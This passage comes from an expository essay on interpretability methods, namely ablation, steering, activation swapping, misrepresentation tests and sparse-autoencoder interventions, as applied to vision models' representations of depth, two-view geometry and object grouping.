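Removing a direction in this way is called ablation. The researcher runs a photograph through the network up to the chosen layer, removes the direction and runs the remaining layers. If the output gets worse across many photographs, and removing random directions does less harm, this is evidence that what the direction carried was necessary for the output, given the rest of the activation. The size of the effect depends on the replacement value. Zero represents a car right at the lens. If cars in the collection are 2 metres away on average, replacing 3 with that average gives (2, 1) and an output of 2, so the output falls by 0.5, compared with 1.5 when the replacement is zero.

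Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction, which turns a into a + αv. With weights (0.5, 1) and α = 2, the activation becomes (5, 1) and the output rises to 3.5. This is evidence of sufficiency, because changing the activation along that direction alone was enough to change the output. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles ordinary photographs. If the first unit had the same value in every photograph, steering it could still change the output a lot, but the unit would explain none of the differences between the model's answers.

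Activation swapping tests whether the state plays the role that the explanation assigns to it. Suppose a photograph of a car 8 metres away produces the activation (8, 4) and the output 8. The researcher copies only the part along v into the first photograph's activation:

a′ = a + (v·b − v·a)v,

where b is the second photograph's activation. The result is (8, 1), with an output of 5. An explanation on which v carries the distance, and each metre adds 0.5 to the output, predicts exactly this number. An ablation usually tests only the vaguer prediction that the output will get worse. Swapping the whole activation would simply reproduce the second photograph's output of 8, which tests nothing about v.

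Many swapping experiments copy a whole activation from a second input that differs from the first in just one property. Harding notes that such pairs are easy to find only in artificial settings, such as two sentences that differ in a pronoun. Edited photographs like those of Klotz and colleagues can also provide such pairs. Harding adds that the researcher has to assume that the model represents the second input correctly. If the model has misjudged the distance of a car in the second input, for example, the swap inserts an error that the researcher treats as correct.

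### Harding's two tests

Harding turned her use condition and her misrepresentation condition into two tests. Both rely on probes because nobody knows in what form the later layers read a property.

The test of use removes the information about a property. Let g be a probe that gives a probability for each answer, such as 95% for "wheel" and 5% for "no wheel". Its uncertainty, measured by the entropy H, is about 0.29 bits, and it would rise to 0.97 bits if the probabilities were 60% and 40%. The changed activation a′ has to make every accurate probe less certain:

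H(g(a′)) > H(g(a)).

"Every" covers all the probes that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, perhaps all linear ones. A single probe isn't enough because an activation may carry the same information twice. If the probe relies on one copy and the later layers on the other, removing the probe's copy doesn't change the output, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model ignores the property. A common remedy is iterative null space projection, in which researchers fit a linear probe, remove its direction and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe may still succeed afterwards, and that the procedure can damage the representation of other properties.

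She therefore adds a control condition. For any other property Y, the predictions of accurate probes should stay nearly the same:

D(g_Y(a) ‖ g_Y(a′)) ≈ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probe's predictions before and after the change. No researcher can check every other property. Harding suggests checking those that appear in rival explanations, keeping the change small and comparing it with random changes of the same size.

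The output also has to get worse "in an expected way". Harding's example is a language model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the state represents whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two probabilities closer together. A switch to "was" might also count as worse, but it wouldn't show that the state represented number. In the vision model, removing "wheel" from the state for the street photograph should make "car" less probable relative to things without wheels. If the model starts to answer "lorry", it has probably lost something else. If the model's labels for photographs of birds change, the intervention has damaged information it should have left alone.

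Harding's other test corrects a state that seems to be wrong. For the café table that switched on the wheel unit and was labeled "car", the researcher changes the activation until every accurate probe's prediction is closer to the correct answer, "no wheel", while keeping the predictions for other properties about the same. If "car" then loses support and "table" gains it, the state misrepresented the table and the error contributed to the wrong label. This test is for photographs that the model gets wrong, while the test of use works best on those it gets right.

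Copying in a state from another photograph can't replace correcting the state, because it shows what the model would do if it treated this table like the other object, which isn't necessarily what it would do if it represented this table correctly. Harding proposes adjusting the activation in small steps that reduce the probe's error, with a penalty for changing what other probes predict. One of those other probes should be for "car". If the wheel direction also carries some general evidence for cars, moving the activation against that direction could fix the label without showing that the model had mistaken anything for a wheel.

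### Which claims the evidence supports

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. The lowest level concerns associations, the next the effects of interventions, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. The paper is about language models, but its distinctions also apply to the wheel explanation.

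| Evidence | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts whether a wheel is in view | This layer carries information about wheels | The model uses that information |
| Ablating the direction lowers the average score for "car" | Changing the state affects the score on the tested photographs | This is the only route to the label, or it works the same way in new kinds of photograph |
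| Steering along the direction raises the score | The direction gives some control over the output | The model represents wheels with this direction |
| Changing the state reverses the label of one photograph | The change would have altered this label | The same holds for other photographs |

The term "necessity" needs care in the second row because an average drop doesn't show whether any particular label depended on the wheel state. Some photographs may contain enough other evidence. Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction used for steering may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. The claim that the model represents a concept with that direction is stronger if steering works on new kinds of input, changes little else and combines predictably with other interventions.

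They consider claims about particular cases very hard to establish, which seems partly too pessimistic for an image classifier. A researcher can run the same photograph again with one state changed and see exactly what the network would have done, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient a different treatment on the same day. But the rerun alone can't establish whether the change amounts to "the same photograph, as if no wheel were in view".

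In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to assert more than the evidence supported. Many of these claims used words such as "encodes" for results from probes or interventions. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, hand-picked ten papers and checked whether any had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would establish its causal claim. None did, nor did any of the 30 papers in a second check. Counting only dedicated sections is a narrow test, since a paper can state an assumption anywhere. But an ablation result rests on assumptions, and several of them often fail.

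### How interventions mislead

Interventions can push activations outside their normal range. Suppose the first unit takes values between 2 and 9 in ordinary photographs, and the output is

0.5a₁ + a₂ + 5·max(0, a₁ − 10).

The last term is always zero for ordinary photographs. Under the rule that holds within the normal range, steering the first unit from 3 to 12 should raise the output from 2.5 to 7, but the actual output is 17. The extra 10 comes from a part of the network that no photograph has ever activated.

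In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues found that activations changed by an intervention often differ from natural ones, across a wide range of intervention methods. The difference can be harmless. With the readout weights (0, 1) from the first example, the first unit could rise to 1,000 without affecting the output. They call the difference pernicious when it triggers behaviour that the network doesn't normally show. They also modified a training loss used to find interventions, which made the interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs, though only in synthetic tasks.

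A change can also work through a dormant pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. Suppose units 1 and 3 both equal the distance to the car, and unit 2 is always zero. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, and unit 1 has no effect on it. Because unit 2 is zero, only unit 3 determines the output. A car at 3 metres gives the activation (3, 0, 3) and the output 3, while a car at 8 metres gives (8, 0, 8) and the output 8.

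Suppose a researcher swaps activations along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The swap splits the 5-metre difference in unit 1 equally between the two units, so the first activation becomes (5.5, 2.5, 3). The output is 2 × 2.5 + 3 = 8, the same as for the second photograph. The swap changes the output only because it moves half of the difference from unit 1, which has no effect on the output, into unit 2, which never varies in ordinary photographs. The researcher would still seem to have found the direction that carries distance.

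Three checks expose the illusion here. The researcher can drop unit 1 from the direction and swap unit 2 alone, which changes nothing because unit 2 is zero in both photographs. The researcher can also compare how much the two parts of the direction vary across ordinary photographs. Finally, the researcher can swap the full values of units 1 and 2, which gives (8, 0, 3) and leaves the output at 3.

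The same thing can happen in trained networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a language-model task in which one of the illusory directions studied by Makelov and colleagues reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Swapping the layer's whole state gave −8% on the same measure. However, a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole state, so such a mismatch suggests that a direction is illusory but doesn't prove it. Wu and colleagues replied that effects like those Makelov and colleagues found can still be meaningful.

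*Whose Effect Is It?* also points out that such a swap can keep activations at their natural scale. In the three-unit network, the illusory swap moves the activation by about 3.5, half the distance of 7.1 between the two photographs' activations. Checking that a change is small therefore isn't enough to rule out an illusory swap. The risk of one is greatest when researchers train the direction to produce the effect they hope to see.

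Backup pathways can hide a unit's effect on the output. If two units both hold the same distance and the next layer takes the larger of the two values, removing either unit leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would reduce the output to zero. Harding gives such backup mechanisms as one reason for caution about interventions in early layers, where many later steps can cancel or distort an effect. She suggests also measuring the change in the next layer's predictions, before later layers can compensate.

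### Suppressing learned directions in vision models

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, brought this kind of testing to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in vision models. They argue that many earlier methods let researchers either interpret a model or control it, but not both. They compare interpretability to genomics, where researchers observe a pattern, form a hypothesis and then experiment. With an SAE, the hypothesis might be that a certain direction stands for sand, and the experiment is to suppress that direction. They trained their SAEs on the activations of vision transformers and found directions for visual patterns as well as for meaningful structures.

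In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) ran experiments of this kind on a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage before the label divides the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 directions on the activations at these positions and chose eight directions that seemed recognisable, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each of the eight, Sharma took the 50 positions in test photographs where the direction was strongest.

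In one experiment, Sharma blurred an area of 3 by 3 grid cells around the strongest position in each photograph. This lowered the score for the correct family by 4.50 on average and changed the predicted family in 22% of cases. Blurring a random area of the same size lowered the score by 1.07 and changed 4.5% of predictions. The effect varied among the eight directions. Blurring changed 54% of predictions for a direction associated with the fairings under the wings, but only 4% for one associated with the Boeing 737's landing gear.

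The other experiment left the photographs unchanged and set the SAE direction to zero at all 49 positions. The score for the correct family fell by 0.098, about 2% of the drop from blurring, and none of the 400 predictions changed. Sharma compared each result with a run in which the SAE rebuilt the activation without suppressing anything, so that errors in the SAE's reconstruction would not be counted as an effect of the direction.

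The first experiment shows that the model relies on something in these areas, but not necessarily on what the SAE direction represents. Blurring affects every cue in the area at once and may also make the picture look unnatural. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several directions and positions, which would fit Klotz and colleagues' finding that SAEs often split a concept. The results fit equally well if the directions only accompany the real cause. Suppressing groups of related directions would help distinguish these explanations.

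Even the small effect is hard to interpret. Suppressing a random direction had almost no effect, but most SAE directions are probably off at any given position, so setting one to zero would usually change nothing. A stricter control would suppress another direction that is on with similar strength. Sharma also picked his eight directions by eye from a single classifier. Still, they show that a recognisable direction in an important part of the picture can have almost no influence on the label by itself.

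Steering has given similar results. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) cites a study of CLIP in which about 10–15% of SAE directions gave meaningful control over the output. That percentage depends on what counts as meaningful, but an SAE direction may not guide the output even if people can recognise what activates it.

### The right cause under the wrong description

Suppose ablating a direction lowers the score for "car" in the expected photographs, the activation stays within its normal range and no dormant pathway is involved. The direction is then a cause of the output. But the ablation acts on the direction itself, so its effect is the same whether the researcher says the direction represents "wheel", "dark circle" or "wheel or café table".

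Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains it with an example that it tentatively credits to Jerry Fodor. Someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. If a state represents whatever it carries information about, then the state active in this person means "horse, or cow at night". The person has therefore made no mistake, because a cow at night fits that description.

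An account of content based only on correlation therefore has trouble explaining how any state could be wrong. Researchers who find a direction that responds to horses and to some cows at night may conclude that it has two meanings, when it has one and sometimes responds in error. Likewise, if they added "or café table" to the wheel detector's description, its response to a café table would no longer count as the error that explains the wrong label.

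One of the dialogue's two speakers describes a possible solution based on function, without endorsing it as the right one. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why hearts evolved, so pumping is the heart's function even when a heart fails to pump. On this view, a state in a network represents horses if training shaped it to switch on for horses, even if it sometimes switches on for cows. Researchers would then have to study the pressures in training as well as the finished network.

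Knowing what a vision model was trained on helps us judge some descriptions of what a state represents more than others. If the training photographs contained thousands of wheels and no café tables, nothing in training can have favoured a response to tables. But if nearly every wheel in those photographs was also a dark circle, we can't tell from the training whether the state represents wheels or dark circles.

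A reader's comment on the dialogue suggests looking at predictions instead. If someone who sees the cow thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may describe the state accurately. If the person confidently expects a horse and a torch then reveals a cow, the state was mistaken. A classifier doesn't predict what a torch would reveal, but researchers can observe how its later layers use a state. If the state represented "wheel or café table", later layers that used it well would raise the scores for both "car" and "table". If they raise "car" and lower "table", they are treating the café table as something with a wheel.

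A state's errors help researchers choose between descriptions of its content, because each description implies a different list of errors that they can compare with the model's actual failures. If the content is "wheel", the state is wrong about the café table, and correcting it should help the model to recognise the table. If the content is "wheel or café table", the state is right, and the wrong label has to come from somewhere else. Harding's correction test can distinguish these descriptions because the correct state would be different under each.

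"Dark circle" is harder to rule out. On that description, too, the state is accurate for the table, and the later layers mistakenly treat a dark circle as strong evidence of a car. Switching the state off would correct the label under either description, so the researcher needs photographs where the two disagree, such as one of a wheel seen from the front, which looks like an upright rectangle. If the state switches on there, "dark circle" is wrong. If it stays off, the state may represent dark circles, or it may represent wheels and have failed to detect this one, and one photograph isn't enough to tell which. Researchers usually collect many such photographs and check which description requires assuming fewer unexplained errors.

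Harding accepts that researchers may sometimes be unable to change the information about one property without changing the information about another. In that case, there may be no fact about which one the state represents, and an explanation that mentions only one of them would be more specific than the model's representation.

### Describing a direction by what it changes

Most descriptions of SAE directions come from the images that activate them most strongly, and those images often have several things in common. Two methods from 2026 start from a direction's effects instead.

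Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used models in which a language model describes the image given to a vision encoder. They gave the encoder a plain white image, added one SAE direction at every position in a layer and asked the language model to describe the image. Because the image was blank, anything described had to come from the direction, the prompt or the language model's tendencies. As controls, they tried random directions of the same length and descriptions belonging to other directions, and both did much worse.

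A description's score is the probability that a picture generated from it activates the direction more than a random photograph does. A useless description would score 0.5. For one layer of the encoder in Google's Gemma 3, descriptions from steering scored 0.675, and descriptions from the five most activating images, with a heatmap of where the direction was active, scored 0.791. Steering the model while showing it the five images raised the score to 0.838.

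Steering alone was therefore the weaker method, but it made different mistakes. Some directions respond to backgrounds such as branches, and the images that activate them often contain a bird. The language model tended to describe the bird when shown these images. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 directions for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active area. In over 40% of them, the heatmap method described an animal while steering described a background. They chose these cases because the methods disagreed, so the error must be rarer among directions in general. The error rate also fell to 6–8% when they covered everything in the images except the active patches.

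Descriptions based on the top images were better when steering independently produced similar ones. This supports Räz's advice to combine methods with different weaknesses. But a white image with one direction added everywhere is unlike anything the encoder normally processes, so a description from steering alone carries the risk that Grant and colleagues identified. Steering also shows how a language model describes the direction, and a classifier may use it differently.

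Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the changed activation back into a picture. If z is how strongly an SAE direction w is active at a patch, they replace the patch's activation h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1)z·w.

The factor γ scales a direction's contribution to the encoder's activation, so 0 removes it, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. The method adds only the resulting change to the original activation, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the result. A separate decoder, trained to rebuild images from the encoder's activations, then produces a picture for each value of γ. In one case, the top images suggested that a direction was related to pale tail feathers, tail position or birds in flight. Increasing the direction's contribution turned the tail white in the decoded picture, which favours the explanation based on colour.

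To test whether reconstructed pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a direction and had it choose which of two similar photographs activates that direction more. They tested 1,000 directions per setting, with five pairs of photographs for each direction. On photographs of North American birds, with DINOv3 as the encoder, accuracy was 66.3% with strongly activating images alone, 73.0% with weakly activating images added, and 74.8% with the reconstructed pictures added as well. Similar additions improved accuracy in seven of eight settings and slightly reduced it in the other.

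The gain is modest, and showing examples that a direction does not respond to helped more than the intervention did. The test may understate the pictures' value because it measures how well someone predicts activations. A description can predict activations well and still name the wrong one of two properties that usually occur together, which is the mistake the pictures are meant to reveal.

Gu and colleagues also fed the edited pictures back into the encoder to check whether its measure of the feature had risen or fallen as intended. For directions in single patches, it did so only 64.4% of the time. Either the direction or the decoder could have caused the failures.

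The result was better, at 87.0%, for directions in the extra vector, which belongs to no patch and which classifiers often use. The decoder can't turn this vector into a picture, so Gu and colleagues calculated which patch directions most affected the target direction and changed the patches along a weighted combination of them. In a comparison on 128 such target directions, simply following the gradient spoiled the pictures at low strengths, while combinations of more than 32 patch directions changed the target more and unrelated directions less.

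These pictures are evidence about what a direction represents, but they don't show whether any label depends on it. In Sharma's classifier, a picture of brighter cabin windows might have confirmed the description of the window direction, but none of the model's predictions changed when he removed that direction.

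## Depth, two-view geometry and object grouping put to the tests

Other researchers have had more success than Sharma at changing states that carry spatial information. They have studied three kinds of this information in some detail: depth, the geometry that links two photographs of a scene, and the grouping of patches into objects. The same four questions apply to each. Do the activations carry the information? Do they carry more of it than a suitable baseline? Does changing them change the output as the explanation predicts? Does the description of what they represent hold up against rival descriptions?

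### Depth in an image generator

An image generator could represent only the depth that the finished picture will appear to have. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for a representation of this apparent depth in an early version of Stable Diffusion, which turns a written prompt into a picture. Its training included no depth measurements. The model removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, in 15 steps in this study, and a separate component then expands the result into pixels.

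The researchers generated 1,000 pictures and discarded any that were corrupted, explicit or violent, or that lacked depth or a clear main object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 to train probes and 371 to test them. Distances can't be measured in generated scenes, so two other models supplied the labels. One marked the most eye-catching object in each picture as the foreground object. The other, MiDaS, estimated depth at every pixel.

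MiDaS gives values proportional to the inverse of distance, so the bollard, bicycle and car in the street example would get values in the ratio 4:2:1. A probe that reproduces these values preserves the order of the distances but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In the MiDaS values, the gap between bollard and bicycle is twice the gap between bicycle and car, but in the street it is half.

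Chen and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each self-attention layer at each step. They scored the foreground probes by the Dice coefficient,

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the area the probe marks and B is the labelled area. A perfect match scores 1. At the last step, probes in the second half of the network averaged 0.85, while the best probe on a network with random weights reached 0.30. For depth, the root mean square error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for the random network.

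At step 5, when people could make out almost nothing in the picture, the probes did nearly as well, with a Dice score of 0.84 and a depth error of 0.53. MiDaS itself failed on the partly cleaned pictures until about step 11. Probes on the component that expands the compressed picture scored only 0.15 for the foreground object at step 5. The generator's layers therefore held information that a linear probe couldn't find in the compressed picture alone.

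To test whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues took the outline of the foreground object in each test picture and moved it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They did this five times per picture. With the probe's weights fixed, they adjusted the activations during the first five steps of generation until the probe's output showed the object in its new place. The generator then finished the picture with the same prompt and starting noise.

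If the activations determine where the object goes, the object in the new picture should fill the moved outline. The median Dice score between the two was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without any intervention. The baseline is well above zero because the moved outline of a large object still overlaps the object's original position. Moving the whole depth map in a similar way lowered the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63.

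These results are good evidence that the altered activations affect the picture's layout, but the comparison is with unaltered activations, not with random changes of the same size. The depth result also has a simpler explanation, which is that the early activations may hold a rough plan of where shapes and colours will go, with no separate record of distance. Shifting that plan sideways would shift both the finished picture and its depth map.

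A more specific test would change an object's distance but not its place in the picture. Chen and colleagues came closest in a few examples where they added a second object to the internal depth map and gradually increased its distance. The generator drew a second object that seemed to recede and sometimes became blurred. In one case it also became smaller, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had already shrunk the object in the edited map to match perspective. The blur is harder to explain by a plan of shapes alone. They made each example by hand, so there are no figures for the whole test set.

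Later work has mostly confirmed that image generators carry information about depth. Gyeongnyeon Kim and co-authors had independently found depth information in another diffusion model at about the same time, though they needed a nonlinear probe. *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) reports that linear probes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 quickly reached scores of about 0.36 to 0.65 for 3D structure, while probes on random vectors of the same length stayed at about 0.08. But in this comparison the researchers trained and tested each probe on the same sample, and random vectors are easier to beat than an untrained network.

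A plan of the picture could still explain the depth finding. At every step, subtracting a diffusion model's predicted noise gives its current guess at the finished result. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) lists the depth finding among earlier results and points out that none of them compares a probe on the internal states with an equally flexible probe on this guess. Chen and colleagues instead compared their probe with MiDaS run on the noisy picture, which is a much weaker baseline. If a probe could read depth equally well from the guess, the layers might contain no information about distance beyond what is in an early draft of the picture.

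A related problem arises in models that take photographs as input. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) accepts the depth finding, and its own study of viewing direction adds a control that measurements of the image alone can't pass. Photographs like the one of the lamp hanging close to the camera could serve the same purpose for depth.

Random interventions would fill the other gap, and *From Edges to Depth* (2026) includes them in a test of a vision transformer. The researchers remove the probe's depth direction from every state and compare the damage with that from removing each of ten random directions. They also swap only the part of the activation along the depth direction between 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths, and measure how far this shifts the readings of depth probes in later layers. The swap can distinguish a signal that later layers carry forward from one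 that they partly recompute. But a probe's reading isn't an output of the model, so the swap can't show that the model uses depth for anything.

### Two photographs of one scene

Suppose two cameras photograph the street from different places. The top of the bollard in the first photograph could lie at any distance along the ray that runs from the camera through that point. Seen from the second camera, this ray is a line, and the top of the bollard has to appear somewhere on it. This constraint is called epipolar geometry. A table of three by three numbers, the fundamental matrix F, gives the line for every point. If x₁ = (u₁, v₁, 1) and x₂ = (u₂, v₂, 1) are the horizontal and vertical positions of the same point in the two photographs, then

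x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0.

When two identical cameras are side by side and point in the same direction, this reduces to v₁ = v₂. If the top of the bollard is 240 pixels up in one photograph, it must be 240 pixels up in the other. How far it shifts sideways depends on its distance from the cameras.

A standard measure of how badly a matrix fits a pair of matching points is the Sampson error,

d = (x₂ᵀ F x₁)² / (‖(F x₁)₁:₂‖² + ‖(Fᵀ x₂)₁:₂‖²),

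where the subscript 1:2 keeps only the first two numbers of each vector. For the side-by-side cameras it equals (v₁ − v₂)²/2, so a mismatch of 2 pixels gives a root error of about 1.4 pixels. In well-calibrated systems the error is usually below one or two pixels.

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, asked whether the reconstruction models VGGT, DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3 use this geometry. Older reconstruction programs find matching points, compute F from them and then work out the camera positions. These models go from photographs to 3D structure in a single pass and were not trained to output F.

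The researchers trained a small two-layer network as a probe at each layer to predict the fundamental matrix F. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the error fell sharply around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling afterward. In DUSt3R, the probe already did well in the early layers of the part that combines the two photographs. A linear probe had larger errors but showed the same trends. The predicted matrices nearly satisfied an algebraic condition that every true fundamental matrix meets, although the probe's training did not enforce it.

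The sharp change in the middle layers is more informative than the probe's success in the last layers. VGGT's training rewards accurate camera positions and lens settings, and F can be calculated from these, so any accurate model of this kind must carry the information somewhere near its output. The change in the middle layers suggests where to look for the process that produces the information.

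Bratulić and colleagues found a likely mechanism in attention heads that match patches between the two images. Using computer-generated scenes where the correct matches were known, they checked which patch in the second image each head weighted most heavily for a given patch in the first. In roughly layers 10 to 16 of VGGT, starting just before F became easy to recover, many heads gave the correct match the most weight. Earlier layers tended to match patches by meaning, for example linking a chair leg in one view to a chair leg in the other, but not necessarily the same one.

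The researchers then disabled the best-matching heads by setting their attention to zero. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the Sampson error computed from the models' predicted camera positions grew so large that they regard it as complete failure. Disabling just four heads in one layer of VGGT did serious damage, while doing the same to randomly chosen early or late layers had no significant effect. DUSt3R was also sensitive to the loss of its matching heads, including those in early layers, and the two broadest interventions left it without a valid camera position in 72% of cases.

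A separate study supports the importance of the middle layers. While trying to make VGGT faster, Wang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found in *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* that attention between photographs in the middle layers concentrates on a small number of patch pairs, which tend to show the same point in the scene. Skipping this attention in a single middle layer clearly harmed the estimates of camera position, while skipping it in early or late layers made little difference.

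This finding also reveals a weakness in the comparison with random layers. If the middle layers matter more for any reason, disabling heads there will do more damage than disabling heads elsewhere, whether or not those heads match points. A stricter control would disable other heads in the same middle layers.

Bratulić and colleagues partly address this with narrower interventions. In the narrowest, they left the heads running and removed only the attention between patches that show the same point. The error still rose in all three models, though by less, probably because neighbouring patches supply much the same information. They caution that the interventions don't prove that matching alone produces the geometry, since the same heads may do other things.

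Their tests of VGGT with white squares covering patches in one of two images complicate the description further. About half of the heads that had matched the hidden points before they were covered still attended to the right places, and the camera estimates got only slightly worse. Two older methods based on matching visible points did much worse. VGGT seems to fill in the hidden parts, perhaps because it builds on DINOv2, whose training includes recovering hidden parts of pictures. The cameras in this test were only 10 to 25 degrees apart, so the matches of nearby visible patches may also have been a good guide to where the hidden points were.

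Another test used identical objects arranged in a circle. VGGT coped better than the older methods when shadows made the objects distinguishable, but every method failed when nothing did. VGGT therefore relies on both geometry and learned expectations about appearance. It is better described as estimating where each point would appear in the other photograph than as matching points that appear in both, because some heads locate points that one photograph doesn't show. This description also allows for the fact that estimates about hidden points can be wrong.

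### Whether two photographs overlap

A reconstruction program has to determine whether two photographs show any of the same surfaces before it matches points between them. In *What VGGT Knows About Overlap*, Ziliotto, Serafini and colleagues (2026) tested whether VGGT's activations contain this information, although VGGT was never trained to predict it. They kept VGGT fixed and trained an additional network of about 7.5 million parameters. This network computes an overlap score from each layer and combines the scores using weights that depend on the pair of photographs.

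The test scenes were indoor spaces not used in training. The researchers treated each pair of overlapping photographs as a link and calculated the score by dividing the number of correctly predicted links by the number of all links that were either predicted or real. When photographs were given in pairs, the trained network scored 0.85 on one collection, while comparing VGGT's activations by cosine similarity scored 0.50 and the best earlier method built for the task scored 0.56. When the models received larger sets of photographs together, the trained network scored 0.74 and human annotators scored 0.72.

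A network with 7.5 million weights can do a lot of computation itself, so the score of 0.85 doesn't show that VGGT had already computed the overlap. The most useful control restricts the network's input to certain VGGT layers. The score for pairs fell to 0.30 with only the first 12 layers but was 0.84 with only the last 11, almost as good as with all of them. The same kind of network therefore can't find overlap in just any activations, and VGGT's later layers must make it much easier to recover.

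For pairs that don't overlap, the trained network gives layer 17 the most weight. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that late layers of VGGT specialise in judging overlap, although they acknowledge their evidence is correlational. *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations* (2026) examined the layers from which VGGT computes depth and also found layer 17 the most informative. Unless the two studies number the layers differently, layer 17 is not reserved for judging overlap. Inconsistent depths may simply make it easy to recognise that two views share no surfaces.

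None of these studies changed the overlap signal and observed the effect on the reconstruction. Wang and colleagues found that VGGT's camera estimates stay fairly accurate without its late attention layers, which gives some reason to doubt that a signal formed there contributes much to those estimates. A direct test would alter the signal for two overlapping photographs and check whether VGGT stops aligning them.

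### Patches of one object

One object in a photograph usually covers many of a vision transformer's patches. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell from two patches' activations, x and y, whether they belong to the same object. Their most successful probe computes

p = σ(xᵀ W y + b),

where W is a table of learned weights and σ converts the result into a probability.

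This probe multiplies the two activations, which an ordinary linear probe can't do. Suppose a layer marks patches of one car with +1 and those of another with −1. The product is +1 for two patches of the same car and −1 for patches of different cars. The sum is +2 for two patches of the first car, −2 for two of the second and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single threshold on the sum separates same-car pairs from different-car pairs. Self-attention also multiplies pairs of activations, so a later layer could in principle use the signal in this form.

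On photographs of everyday scenes, the probe reached 90.2% accuracy for DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches belong to different objects. A threshold on the distance between the two activations reached 77.2%. The signal was weaker in CLIP (82.9%) and in a transformer trained on labels (84.2%), and weakest in MAE (76.3%), which learns by filling in hidden patches. All these models are vision transformers, so the design alone doesn't produce a strong signal.

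Li and colleagues also used a test picture with several similar red cars, two of which were identical. DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them. A transformer can distinguish identical patches only by their position vectors, and the researchers found that position information also faded in the late layers. The model seems to distinguish individual objects first and then merge those of the same kind.

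The evidence that the model uses this signal is weaker than the evidence that it exists. In two middle layers, the probe's answers correlated with the next layer's attention weights at 0.16 and 0.20, so the signal accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in attention.

In a more direct test at layer 18, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's activation that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the photograph. Accuracy fell from 44.1% to 39.2% at dividing the picture into labelled regions and from 35.1% to 28.2% at separating individual objects. Giving all the patches of an object their shared average raised accuracy at separating objects to 37.0%. However, the researchers retrained the component that reads the regions off the altered activations, so these results show what information was left but not how the original system would have responded.

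The effect on DINOv2's own training objective is better evidence. DINOv2 learned to give consistent descriptions of different views of the same picture, and shuffling raised its error on this task from 0.618 to 0.675, or about 9%, without any retraining. But the researchers didn't shuffle an unrelated part of the activation of the same size for comparison, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the activations at all. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between grouping and performance on later tasks.

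### Why "same object" may be the wrong description

Two patches from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well overall even if it fails on distant pairs. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested this by grouping pairs by distance while holding the size of the object roughly constant. The probability that the probe assigns two patches of one object to the same object followed the curve

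P(d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance between them in patches, λ sets how quickly the signal fades and c is the level at which it settles.

For DINOv3 on one collection of photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5, meaning that the gap between the probability and its settling level of 0.43 shrank by about 63% every 5.5 patches. CLIP showed a similar pattern, while MAE had hardly any signal to begin with. The exact value of λ depended on the probe and on how Singal grouped the distances, but all three kinds of probe he tried on DINOv2 and DINOv3 showed a decline.

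The fading explains why the signal is less reliable for large objects. On another collection, the probe joined 97.5% of pairs from objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of pairs from objects that covered 64 or more. If the state represented "same object", the probe should join the two ends of a bus as strongly as two neighbouring patches of its door.

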